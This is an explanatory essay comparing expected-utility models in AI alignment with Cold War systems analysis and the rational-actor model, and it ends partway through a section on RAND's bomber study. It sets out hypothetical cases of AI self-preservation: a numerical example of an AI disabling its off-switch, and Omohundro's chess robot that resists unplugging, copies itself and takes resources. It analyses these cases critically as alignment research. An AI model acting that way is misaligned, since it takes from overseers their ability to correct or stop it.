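# Do expected-utility models of advanced AI repeat the mistakes of Cold War systems analysis?

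## What are expected-utility models, systems analysis and the rational-actor model?

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, often model a very capable AI as an agent that maximizes expected utility. One criticism is that this repeats a mistake of the Cold War, when American analysts used related models to choose weapons and predict what the Soviet Union would do. Later research found that governments often did not behave as those models assumed.

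Expected utility comes from economics and decision theory, systems analysis from military planning, and the rational-actor model from the study of foreign policy. In all three, someone with clear goals compares the options and chooses the best one. People use this idea for quite different purposes, though, so an error in one use may not be an error in another.

### Expected utility

The expected utility of an option A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is its utility.

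The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home gives a 0.6 chance of 0 and a 0.4 chance of 10, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

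Now suppose the same three outcomes have utilities of 2, 4 and 8. Their order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The zero point and the unit make no difference, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option has the higher expected utility.

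Most decision theorists now treat utility in this sense as a measure of preference, not of money or pleasure, and the preferences can be generous or selfish. Albert Madansky explained how utility differs from money in a chapter on uncertainty in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a volume of lectures and essays from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force. Most people would rather toss a coin for $1 than for $100,000, although both bets have an expected value of zero dollars. They would probably still prefer the small bet if the large one paid $110,000 for a win, which would raise its expected value to $5,000. Losing $100,000 hurts more than winning it helps, and a utility function, unlike a sum of dollars, can represent this difference.

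An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices one can represent as always picking the option with the highest expected utility. The standard account of which agents qualify uses four conditions on preferences, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Demski, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, states them for lotteries. In words they come to this:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
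- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent that likes A at least as much as B also likes a chance of A at least as much as the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

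In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that bears their names. It states that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalized the proof of both directions so that a computer could check it.

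Madansky's chapter gives an example of how utilities are assigned. A buyer prefers a Rolls Royce to a Cadillac and a Cadillac to a Chevrolet. One dealer offers a Cadillac for certain. Another, for the same price, offers a gamble between the Rolls and the Chevrolet. The buyer decides that the two offers would be equally attractive if the odds were 60:40 in favor of the Rolls. If the Chevrolet is assigned a utility of 0 and the Rolls a utility of 1, the Cadillac's utility is 0.6.

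That number is enough to settle harder choices. Suppose offer A gives a 30% chance of the Rolls, 55% of the Cadillac and 15% of the Chevrolet, while offer B gives 45%, 33% and 22%. The buyer likes the 60:40 gamble exactly as much as the Cadillac, so it can replace the Cadillac in both offers. Offer A then becomes a 63% chance of the Rolls and offer B a 64.8% chance, with the Chevrolet as the only alternative in both, so the buyer should take B. Continuity guarantees that break-even odds exist, independence permits the replacement, and completeness and transitivity ensure that the buyer can rank all the options consistently.

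This argument doesn't depend on playing the gamble many times. Madansky called it "phony" to defend averages by appealing to repeated trials, since nobody had promised the buyer more than one trial. This matters for national security, where the largest decisions are made only once.

The theorem concerns an agent's choices and implies nothing about what happens inside the agent, though people sometimes read more into it. Madansky said he had no interest in how the buyer arrived at 60:40, so a hunch would do as well as a calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "Reality Condition" for the further premise that if an agent can be represented as having certain beliefs and utilities, it really has them. Several philosophers reject this premise. They point out that the same agent can also be represented as failing to maximize expected utility, if we attribute to it degrees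 of belief that break the laws of probability. We cannot tell from the agent's choices alone which description is right.

The same distinction applies to machines. A powerful agent might be approximately well described as a maximizer without having an explicit utility function from the moment it is turned on, a point made in the LessWrong discussion *another argument against maximizer centric alignment*. Finding out what is inside a system takes evidence other than its behavior. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for such evidence in language models. The researchers fitted utilities to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, then trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a network's internal activity, to recover utilities from that activity. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This is evidence that something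 like utilities exists inside those models, though a probe can find information that the model does not use when it chooses. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, includes the questions of what an agent's goals and beliefs are and how much of them its behavior reveals.

The theorem also does not show that any actual agent, human or artificial, satisfies the axioms. Some people argue separately that capable agents will, because an agent that violates them is open to money pumps, which are series of trades that each seem acceptable to the agent but leave it with something it likes less than what it had. The theorem does not favor any goal over another, so an agent that wants to save lives and one that wants to poison people can both satisfy the axioms.

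### Systems analysis

Systems analysis is a method of comparing alternative forces or policies by their costs and their effects on a chosen objective. It grew out of the operations analysis of the Second World War, when scientists helped commanders use new equipment such as radar and plan better bombing patterns and convoy screens. Those were mostly tactical problems with a known purpose. After the war, analysts at RAND turned to weapons that would take years to develop, and whose purpose and future enemy were less clear. According to Weintraub's review essay *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (2016), the RAND mathematician Edwin Paxson coined the name "systems analysis".

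Around 1950 the analysts began to take on national strategy as well. Experienced military planners in the Pentagon received this coolly, arguing that strategy was an art. But in 1961 Charles Hitch left RAND to become comptroller of the Defense Department under Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and brought program budgeting with him. This system grouped planned spending by objective, tracked each program, and relied on systems analyses to compare possible courses of action. President Johnson later directed all federal departments and agencies to adopt it.

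Quade and Boucher break an analysis into five elements: an objective, the alternatives for reaching it, their costs, a model that estimates what each alternative would do, and a criterion for ranking them. A deliberately simple example by M. G. Weiner in their volume illustrates these elements.

The objective in Weiner's example is to halt an invasion of 60 enemy divisions without nuclear weapons. The alternatives are mixtures of ground divisions and wings of aircraft. Over five years, a division costs $800 million and a wing costs $400 million.

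In the model, one aircraft inflicts 25 casualties each time it attacks, so a wing of 75 aircraft, flying once a day, inflicts 1,875 a day. The defenders' ground forces inflict 50 casualties a day on each enemy division. A division that has lost 30% of its troops leaves the battle. Using these rules, Weiner found two mixtures of forces that would bring the front into balance on the sixteenth day. One has 35 divisions and two wings and costs $28.8 billion. The other has 25 divisions and three wings and costs $21.2 billion. Both include another 15 divisions mobilized during the fighting. The criterion is lowest cost for equal effect, so the mixture with more aircraft is better because it costs $7.6 billion less.

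Weiner then asked readers to find what was wrong with the study, which had many faults. He had picked the figure of 25 casualties arbitrarily from a range of estimates. He had also chosen casualties as the measure of effectiveness after considering tonnage delivered and ground held. A user who accepted the $7.6 billion figure without examining such choices would have learned very little about air power.

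Analysts work through these elements in five overlapping stages. They formulate the problem, search for data and alternatives, evaluate the alternatives with models, interpret the results and, where they can, verify them. Verification is the weak stage in defense work. Analysts could not fire a missile force at the Soviet Union to check an estimate of the damage, so they used simulation instead of experiment. They also repeat the stages, revising the objective, adding alternatives and rebuilding the model until they are satisfied or run out of time or money.

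Systems analysis was supposed to include choosing the objective. Quade's example is a husband shopping for a washing machine. If he already knows he wants one, he only needs to compare capacity with price, which is cost-effectiveness analysis. If the family instead has extra money and could buy a car, a piano or a trip to Europe, the hard part is deciding what they want, and that calls for systems analysis.

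The analysts generally did not think they were computing the best policy for the nation. Some early studies did use large mathematical models to pick an optimum, but by 1968 Quade was writing that defense planning had proved too complicated for a purely quantitative approach. He advised looking for forces that would perform reasonably well under many different futures, even if they were the best choice in none. Alain Enthoven, an Assistant Secretary of Defense under McNamara, went further and said that analysis could not prove any national policy optimal. Formal analysis still relied on experts' judgment, but Quade claimed that it let others retrace its steps and say exactly where they disagreed.

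In this work, expected utility was more an ideal than a routine calculation. Madansky called the theory of decisions under uncertainty "more normative than descriptive" and recommended it as a framework for treating uncertainty and choosing a criterion. Analysts could rarely write down the government's utility function, so they used a measurable quantity instead, such as the number of targets destroyed for each $10 billion spent. In one of Madansky's examples, a planner chooses between two weapon systems without knowing which of two futures will occur. The first system scores 96 in future A and 36 in future B; the second scores 72 in both. A planner who thinks B three times as likely as A computes 0.25 × 96 + 0.75 × 36 = 51 for the first system and 72 for the second, and buys the second. The arithmetic is the same as in the umbrella example, but the numbers now measure a stand-in for what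 the planner wants. The question of how well such stand-ins match the real aim is known as the criterion problem.

### The rational-actor model

Systems analysts recommended what their own side should do, but much Cold War thinking tried to explain what a foreign government had done and predict what it would do next. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968), a political scientist at Harvard and a consultant to RAND, argued that nearly everyone who attempted this relied on the same unstated model. In this model, the nation is a single agent with one set of goals, "the equivalent of a single utility function", one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of what would follow from each. It chooses the alternatives that rank highest by its goals.

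Allison first called this the "rational policy model", and noted that readers of his drafts had suggested other names, including "rational actor". Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives "rational actor" as the name used in the 1971 edition of Allison's book, *Essence of Decision*. Allison compared the model with two rivals, one that explains government action by the routines of large organizations and one that explains it by bargaining among officials.

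With this model, an observer can reason backward from a nation's act to its goal, by assuming that the act was the best way to get something the nation wanted. Allison opens with the example of Americans who were puzzled that the Soviet Union was building defenses against ballistic missiles while its relations with the United States were improving. This is puzzling only to someone who assumes that a single actor with consistent aims chose both policies. An observer can also reason forward from goals to predict an act, as deterrence theory does. If each side can still retaliate after being struck first, an attacker would probably suffer terrible damage, so a rational government will not attack. Allison observed that people were confident in this conclusion because of the calculation, not because they had surveyed past cases.

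Backward inference from acts to goals has a weakness familiar from the representation theorem. For almost any act, an inventive enough observer can find a goal it would serve. Careful analysts tried to limit this by checking each proposed goal against the details of what the government had done. Even so, finding goals that neatly explain an act is weak evidence that anyone held them.

The model also assumes that there is a single actor and that this actor chooses rationally, two assumptions that are easily confused. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are conditions on the preferences of a single agent, and they give no reason to think that a ministry, an army and a ruling party together behave as one. Even if everyone in a government were sensible and pursued consistent aims, the government could still produce policies that no single set of aims would explain.

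Systems analysis and the rational-actor model shared a vocabulary and were both used at RAND, but they fail in different ways. A bad systems analysis leaves a country with the wrong military forces, perhaps because someone measured the wrong thing, while a bad use of the rational-actor model leaves it with a false belief about another actor. Critics who say alignment theory repeats Cold War mistakes tend to treat the two as one.

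Systems analysis and the rational-actor model do overlap in one place. The value of a weapon depends on how the enemy responds to it, so a study of one's own forces needs some picture of the opponent. Madansky's example assigns a probability to each of two possible futures. He pointed out that this omits the most important fact, an active competitor who reacts to the choice. His simplest remedy was to borrow the zero-sum game from game theory, in which the enemy's utilities are the exact negative of one's own, and to choose the option with the best worst-case expected result. A planner can prepare for such an enemy without believing that the real one is like that. The problem arises when someone later treats the planning assumption as a finding about the Soviet government.

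### Three uses of a model of rational choice

People can use a model of rational choice to advise a decision-maker, to describe a real actor, or to describe a limit that actors approach as they become more capable. Different evidence is relevant to each use.

Madansky was thinking of expected-utility models as a way to give advice, as in the umbrella example. Evidence that people often choose otherwise does not refute such advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that expected-utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but that this leaves open how people should decide. The advice goes wrong when it directs people toward the wrong objective, requires probabilities that nobody has, or rests on axioms that demand something unreasonable.

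A descriptive model has to predict behavior correctly, though it can misdescribe how people reach their choices. The rational-actor model that Allison criticized was descriptive in this sense. AI research also uses descriptive models, often of people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point to methods that train AI systems on human choices. Many of these methods assume that the probability of a person choosing option c is proportional to exp(β × EU(c)), where EU(c) is the option's expected utility. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β rises, the person comes closer to always taking the best option. The formula allows for mistakes, but only as noise around the optimum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways: they respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than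 gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Many ordinary decisions are also too hard computationally for anyone to solve exactly.

Alignment theory mostly uses the expected-utility maximizer in the remaining way, as a limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject the idea, report that alignment researchers have traditionally expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to comply with expected-utility theory, even while recognizing that humans often do not. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses this assumption. Its model agent faces a tree of successive decisions. At each fork, it takes the branch that leads to the lottery with the highest expected utility, expecting to choose the same way at later forks. The paper calls this the standard assumption in the machine learning and AI safety literature about instrumental rationality, meaning skill in choosing means.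 It leaves the agent's final goals entirely open.

Evidence that the Soviet Union did not act as a single maximizer refutes a description of the Soviet Union. It counts against the claim that actors approach maximization in the limit of capability only if it also suggests that whatever caused the Soviet Union's departure from maximizing, such as scarce attention or divided authority, persists as actors become more capable. A defender of that claim can reply that a superior machine might have neither problem. Governments are still an awkward example for anyone who expects capability alone to remove these problems. A superpower had far more information, staff and computing than any individual, yet Allison described the maker of its policy as "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors".

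## What work does the expected-utility maximizer do in alignment theory?

Alignment researchers mostly use the expected-utility maximizer to predict what a very capable AI would do when nobody knows its goals. The best-known prediction is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. On this view, a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both try to stop people from switching them off.

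### From Omohundro to the present

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving AI, gave an early and influential version of the argument. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he took the model from von Neumann and Morgenstern and the economists who extended their work. He conceded that it describes human behavior poorly, but expected it to be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people".

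Omohundro's reason was self-improvement. An agent that violates the axioms has what he called vulnerabilities, situations in which it uses up resources and gets nothing it values. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will keep driving in circles. Evolution removes such flaws only where they harm an animal in situations that actually arise. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month, presumably because its ancestors had never encountered one. A machine that could inspect its own design would also look for flaws that had not yet harmed it. He argued that it would therefore end up close to a rational economic agent, whatever its designers started with, whether neural networks or theorem provers.

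One form of the coherence argument holds that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, and that we can therefore represent them as expected-utility maximizers. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The theorems behind the argument don't establish on their own that capable agents can be represented this way, but much of alignment theory has taken that conclusion as a starting point.

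Omohundro derived four "drives" from this model. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists them as efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and energy, so almost any agent does better with more of them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources. The robot also protects its utility function, because a future version with other goals would win fewer games. Omohundro thought an agent could escape the drives if it had explicit goals that contradicted them, though it would be less efficient.

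The philosopher Nick Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In a 2014 book he listed self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources as means that would serve many different final goals. He thought the two theses together outlined an argument that creating a superintelligent machine would, by default, end in existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point about self-preservation more simply in 2019, when he noted that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

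Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, put more weight on the coherence argument itself. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* reconstructs it from Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's work as an argument from money pumps. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* includes a further step, that an agent much smarter than us could spot any inconsistency in itself that we could, so it should look coherent to us. Shah sets this out to dispute what others conclude from it.

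Yudkowsky still relies on instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, compares AIs to drivers, who are headed to many different places but almost all need to stop for fuel. It argues that a superintelligence built with current methods could have a huge variety of final goals, which researchers can't easily predict or shape, but that its intermediate goals are somewhat more predictable. On this account, the AI would be dangerous because it is indifferent to people, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

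Levine's September 2026 survey for mathematicians uses the same model for a different purpose, to work out what an agent believes. It presents the utility maximizer as one of two views of what an agent is and gives two reasons to expect AI agents to fit it. Competition may select against agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. (An agent trained on a reward does not necessarily adopt that reward as its goal.) To see how the model helps reveal beliefs, suppose an agent chooses between two medical treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. Experimenters vary the variable's probability distribution and note when the agent switches treatments. If the agent maximizes expected utility, the two treatments have equal expected utility at that point, so experimenters who know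 its utilities can solve for what it believes about the treatments' effects. A theorem by Richens and Everitt generalizes this method. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent stays close to optimal under many such changes, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of its environment.

Levine calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. The other view in the survey, which comes from neuroscience, treats an agent as a predictor that acts to make its preferred observations come true. It allows approximate beliefs and gives the agent a direct preference for informative observations. Without that preference, choosing actions this way amounts to maximizing expected utility, where utility depends only on what the agent observes. So the alternative is partly a modification of the classical picture.

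### The shutdown example

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the argument about self-preservation. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 100 to finishing its task and 0 to leaving it unfinished. If it allows shutdown, there is a 30% chance that someone stops it before it finishes. It can prevent shutdown, but doing so reduces its utility by 5, perhaps because disabling the switch takes time. Allowing shutdown has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and preventing it has an expected utility of 100 − 5 = 95. The AI therefore prevents shutdown, although nobody gave it a desire to survive.

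More generally, let F be the utility of finishing, S the utility of being stopped, p the probability that someone stops the AI, and c the utility the AI loses by preventing this. Allowing shutdown has expected utility (1 − p)F + pS and preventing it has utility F − c, so the AI prevents shutdown whenever c < p(F − S). In the example, c is 5, which is less than p(F − S) = 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The result is easy to reverse. Each row below changes one number in the example and leaves the rest alone.

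| Change to the example | Allow shutdown | Prevent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 95 |
| Being stopped is worth 90 | 97 | 95 |
| Preventing shutdown costs 40 | 70 | 60 |
| The chance of being stopped is 3% | 97 | 95 |
| Finishing is worth −50 in the cases where people would have stopped it | 70 | 50 |

The AI maximizes expected utility in every row, but it resists only in the first. The original result requires a utility function under which being stopped is much worse than finishing, resisting people matters little in itself, and the value of the task does not depend on whether people want it stopped. The last row drops the third assumption. People usually stop a machine for a reason. If finishing the task would do harm in exactly the cases where people want to stop it, an AI that cares about the harm has a reason to leave the switch alone.

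Open-ended goals make resistance to shutdown much harder to avoid. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro suggested that a chess program's utility might be the total number of games it wins in the future. If staying on is worth a million games, a one-in-100,000 chance of shutdown is an expected loss of 10 games (0.00001 × 1,000,000), which is enough to justify giving up 5 games to prevent it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to an if-then statement about a chess robot that plays no chess once it is off, and reported that a nine-year-old nephew could follow it. The logic is simple, but it is hard to know whether real systems will have utilities like the ones in the first row.

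Maximizing expected utility doesn't by itself imply that an AI will resist being switched off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. An AI that always lets people switch it off can therefore be a perfect expected-utility maximizer. To predict resistance, alignment theorists also have to make an assumption about what the AI values. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for example, the advanced AI has a utility function that assigns value to states of the world, unlike reinforcement learning agents that only maximize their expected reward.

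### Does maximizing expected utility lead to power-seeking?

One way to avoid guessing an AI's goals is to treat them as random and ask what most goals would favor. Two philosophers have done this and reached different conclusions.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, begins by distinguishing the claim that power or resources would be valuable to an AI from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and would probably fail. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the second claim, but people often support it with evidence for the first.

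Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigns a random number to how much Sia would like each way the world could turn out. The numbers all have the same average, are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and are independent of one another. Sia maximizes expected utility and faces a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences. For any set of desires that favors the first action, there is an equally likely mirror-image set that favors the second, so Sia is equally likely to choose either one, however one describes the actions.

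In a one-off version of the shutdown example where Sia's desires are random, Sia is as likely to allow shutdown as to prevent it. The earlier example simply assumed that finishing the task was worth 100 points more than being stopped.

With three or more actions, there is a small bias toward actions that leave less to chance. An action's expected utility is an average over its possible results, so if many different results are possible, good and bad ones tend to cancel out. An action with one certain result is more likely to have an extreme expected utility, and so more likely to have the highest (or lowest) on the menu. When the random numbers follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ × √(Σ P(W)²), where P(W) is the probability of each result W. That gives σ for a certain result and about 0.71σ for a coin toss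 between two. In Gallow's illustration, the three available actions have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. This bias has no obvious connection with seizing power, since acquiring new technology or a better mind might well make the future less predictable to Sia.

Sequences of choices are more relevant, since instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Suppose five prizes come up, one a day, and each day Sia can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait. If all five are equally likely to be Sia's favorite, Sia takes the first only one time in five, so Sia does tend to keep options open.

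Gallow argues that this differs from a tendency to survive. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of death and leads to the same choice again if Sia lives. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that sticks to its plans is much more likely to play.

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose that Sia can keep its present desires and later choose between two prizes, or change its desires and certainly end up choosing the first. Keeping them gives Sia the better of two results, while changing them gives it a third, the first prize with changed desires. If the random values Gallow assigns to all three results come from the same distribution, keeping the present desires is the better choice two times in three.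 Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Overall, Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more sympathetic. It defines power by the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. An agent in the stronger position can always choose the lottery it would have chosen in the weaker one, and for some goals the extra lottery is better. So an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the stronger position. If the stronger position expands the available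 lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

Survival fits this definition with a little idealization. A destroyed agent has no choices left, so only one lottery over outcomes remains. A surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and would have other options too.

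Gallow would not readily grant that last step. Gallow treats a future in which Sia survives and does nothing as a different result from one in which Sia is destroyed, and Sia might prefer either. Tarsney treats them as the same final outcome. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI will care only about the final outcome or also about how it gets there. In the shutdown table, an AI that strongly dislikes resisting people belongs in the row where resistance lowers utility by 40. Tarsney accepts that such an aversion would rule out any guarantee of power-seeking, but replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so power might still be the better bet. That seems fair if we really know nothing, but developers are trying to instill this aversion, and if training succeeds even partly, it is wrong to assume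 total ignorance.

Tarsney also finds a limit to how much the idea can predict, because real options usually involve tradeoffs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that thinks three outcomes are perfect and one is terrible gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one of the four gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Neither position is more powerful for agents in general. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict in every case what random agents are likely to choose.

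The results are stronger where near-absolute power is available. If an agent could gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, almost any goal would make that power attractive, unless the agent is already doing well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still count instrumental convergence among the reasons for concern, but they make a similar concession using an analogy with nation-states. A state can want power without wanting to obliterate its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the people living there.

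Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk rests on a strong version of the instrumental convergence claim, and that neither the leading informal defense nor the formal power-seeking theorems establish it. Tarsney agrees that the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and the situations they face. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more basic problem. These arguments rely on some account of what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin thinks two standard accounts undermine them.

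On balance, expected-utility maximization does not by itself imply power-seeking. It gives an agent a reason to seek power when the agent's utility depends mostly on final outcomes and it has a realistic chance of gaining a lot of control without giving up much. Gallow and Tarsney both assume random goals for the sake of argument, and neither defends this as a description of trained systems. A developer who trains an AI for a particular task has at least some influence over its goals.

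### Descent from Cold War rationality

Omohundro named von Neumann and Morgenstern as his source, so there is little doubt that alignment theory and Cold War strategy share an origin. Several authors think this history is also important for understanding modern computing.

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson and five co-authors, covers the period from the end of the Second World War to the early 1980s and describes a campaign in the American human sciences to redefine rationality as optimizing, formal, algorithmic and mechanical. The "rational actors" included chess players, business firms, computers and nuclear superpowers. Anything that followed the right rules could count as rational, whether or not it understood what it was doing.

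Amadae (2018) argues in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that if a procedure consists of a finite set of exact instructions and always gives the same answer, the person carrying it out doesn't need to understand its purpose, and a machine can replace that person. She connects this with military command systems that planners wanted to keep working after a nuclear attack killed the people in charge. The result, she argues, was a theory of agency that makes no distinction in principle between people and artificial intelligences and suits conflict better than cooperation.

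Omohundro's argument has the feature Amadae describes, since he said the same pressures would apply whatever an AI's goal was and whatever techniques its builders used. But Amadae objects to strategists who accepted a kind of rationality without moral judgment. Omohundro was warning people about building a machine with that kind of rationality, and he compared the unmodified chess robot to a human sociopath.

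In *The Irrational Decision* (2026), Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, follows mathematical optimization from mid-century planning problems to machine learning. According to Reboot's review, *How We Became (Ir)rational*, he argues that people have extended a useful tool far beyond the problems it suits. One early problem was to find the cheapest adequate diet for an American. The answer cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, a review by a researcher who has spent a career working on optimization, concludes that optimization works only where someone can specify and measure the objective precisely, and that people often substitute a bad proxy and declare it perfect.

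The diet is a helpful case because the optimization was correct. Whoever set the problem had left out whether anyone would want to eat the result, and the same method would have given a better menu with a different objective.

Foka-Kavalieraki (2025) disputes this history in *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, arguing that rational choice theory had at least two separate traditions. The axiomatic tradition developed at Princeton and RAND, largely with government money, and aimed at better planning and control. The other, at the University of Chicago, was empirical, favored markets and studied the choices people actually make. The two had little to do with each other and were sometimes hostile. In 1963 the Chicago economist Ronald Coase wrote a report for RAND that proposed auctioning radio frequencies, and RAND suppressed it. Foka-Kavalieraki complains that both Amadae and Erickson et al. leave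 Chicago out, while other critics blame Chicago for assumptions that its economists had rejected.

Alignment theory is still related to Cold War thought despite this objection, because Omohundro's model comes from the axiomatic side. But the objection makes "Cold War rationality" a less useful label. Even the axiomatic tradition included people who disagreed about its central assumption. Herbert Simon, who worked in the same government-funded circles, developed bounded rationality (decision-making under limits of knowledge, time and computation) as a criticism of the all-knowing agent in early game theory. If coming from those circles were evidence of error, Simon's criticism would be as suspect as the model he criticized.

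Ancestry is also weak evidence because Cold War institutions used the same mathematics for many purposes, and it did not fail in all of them. Amadae notes that linear programming, which is closely related mathematically to the zero-sum game, helped solve logistics problems such as the Berlin Airlift. Alignment theorists also adopted only some of the Cold War ideas. The shutdown example has no enemy and doesn't assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. Strategic ideas do sometimes appear, though. In 2008 Omohundro described an exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, to the rule that agents protect their utility functions. An agent in a conflict might deter its rivals by giving itself a desire for costly revenge and letting them know.

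To show that alignment theory repeats a mistake of Cold War systems analysis, a critic has to find the same faulty step in both. One candidate is a mismatch between a measure and the real aim, but the two fields have used this idea differently. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot whose utility is the number in its internal win counter could increase that number directly. He raised this as a reason to be careful about utility functions, whereas a systems analyst had to pick some measure and base a recommendation on it.

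The assumption of a single actor is a more promising candidate for a repeated mistake. In a 2007 talk, Omohundro offered American corporations as analogs of resource-seeking AIs because they have a mandate to maximize profit. That treats a large organization as one agent with one goal, much as the rational-actor model treats a government. In 2008 he said that a system made of many parts can be irrational as a whole because its parts are each rational but in conflict, and he thought such systems could become rational over time. The governments Allison described had such conflicts too, and plenty of reason to resolve them. An AI that could rewrite its own parts might resolve them more easily than a president who has to work through departments, but only if those parts can't influence the rewriting.

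## What went wrong when systems analysts chose the wrong objective?

In RAND's first large systems analysis, Edwin Paxson's team looked for the best bombers and atomic bombs for attacking the Soviet Union. The Air Force rejected the recommendation they made in March 1950. People often cite the study as a careful analysis with the wrong objective, though it had other faults.

### Paxson's bomber study

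The study grew out of an ambition to treat war as a mathematical problem. As Watts recounts in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017), the mathematician Warren Weaver hoped that analysts could calculate a weapon's "military worth", meaning what it achieved minus what it cost. Paxson, who shared this hope, took charge of the core analyses in 1947 and set out to describe every part of an atomic attack on Soviet industry in equations.

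The work kept growing, and in 1949 RAND's president pressed the team for results. Paxson then narrowed the problem to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget to buy and run a bomber force for four years. The finished study covered more than 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

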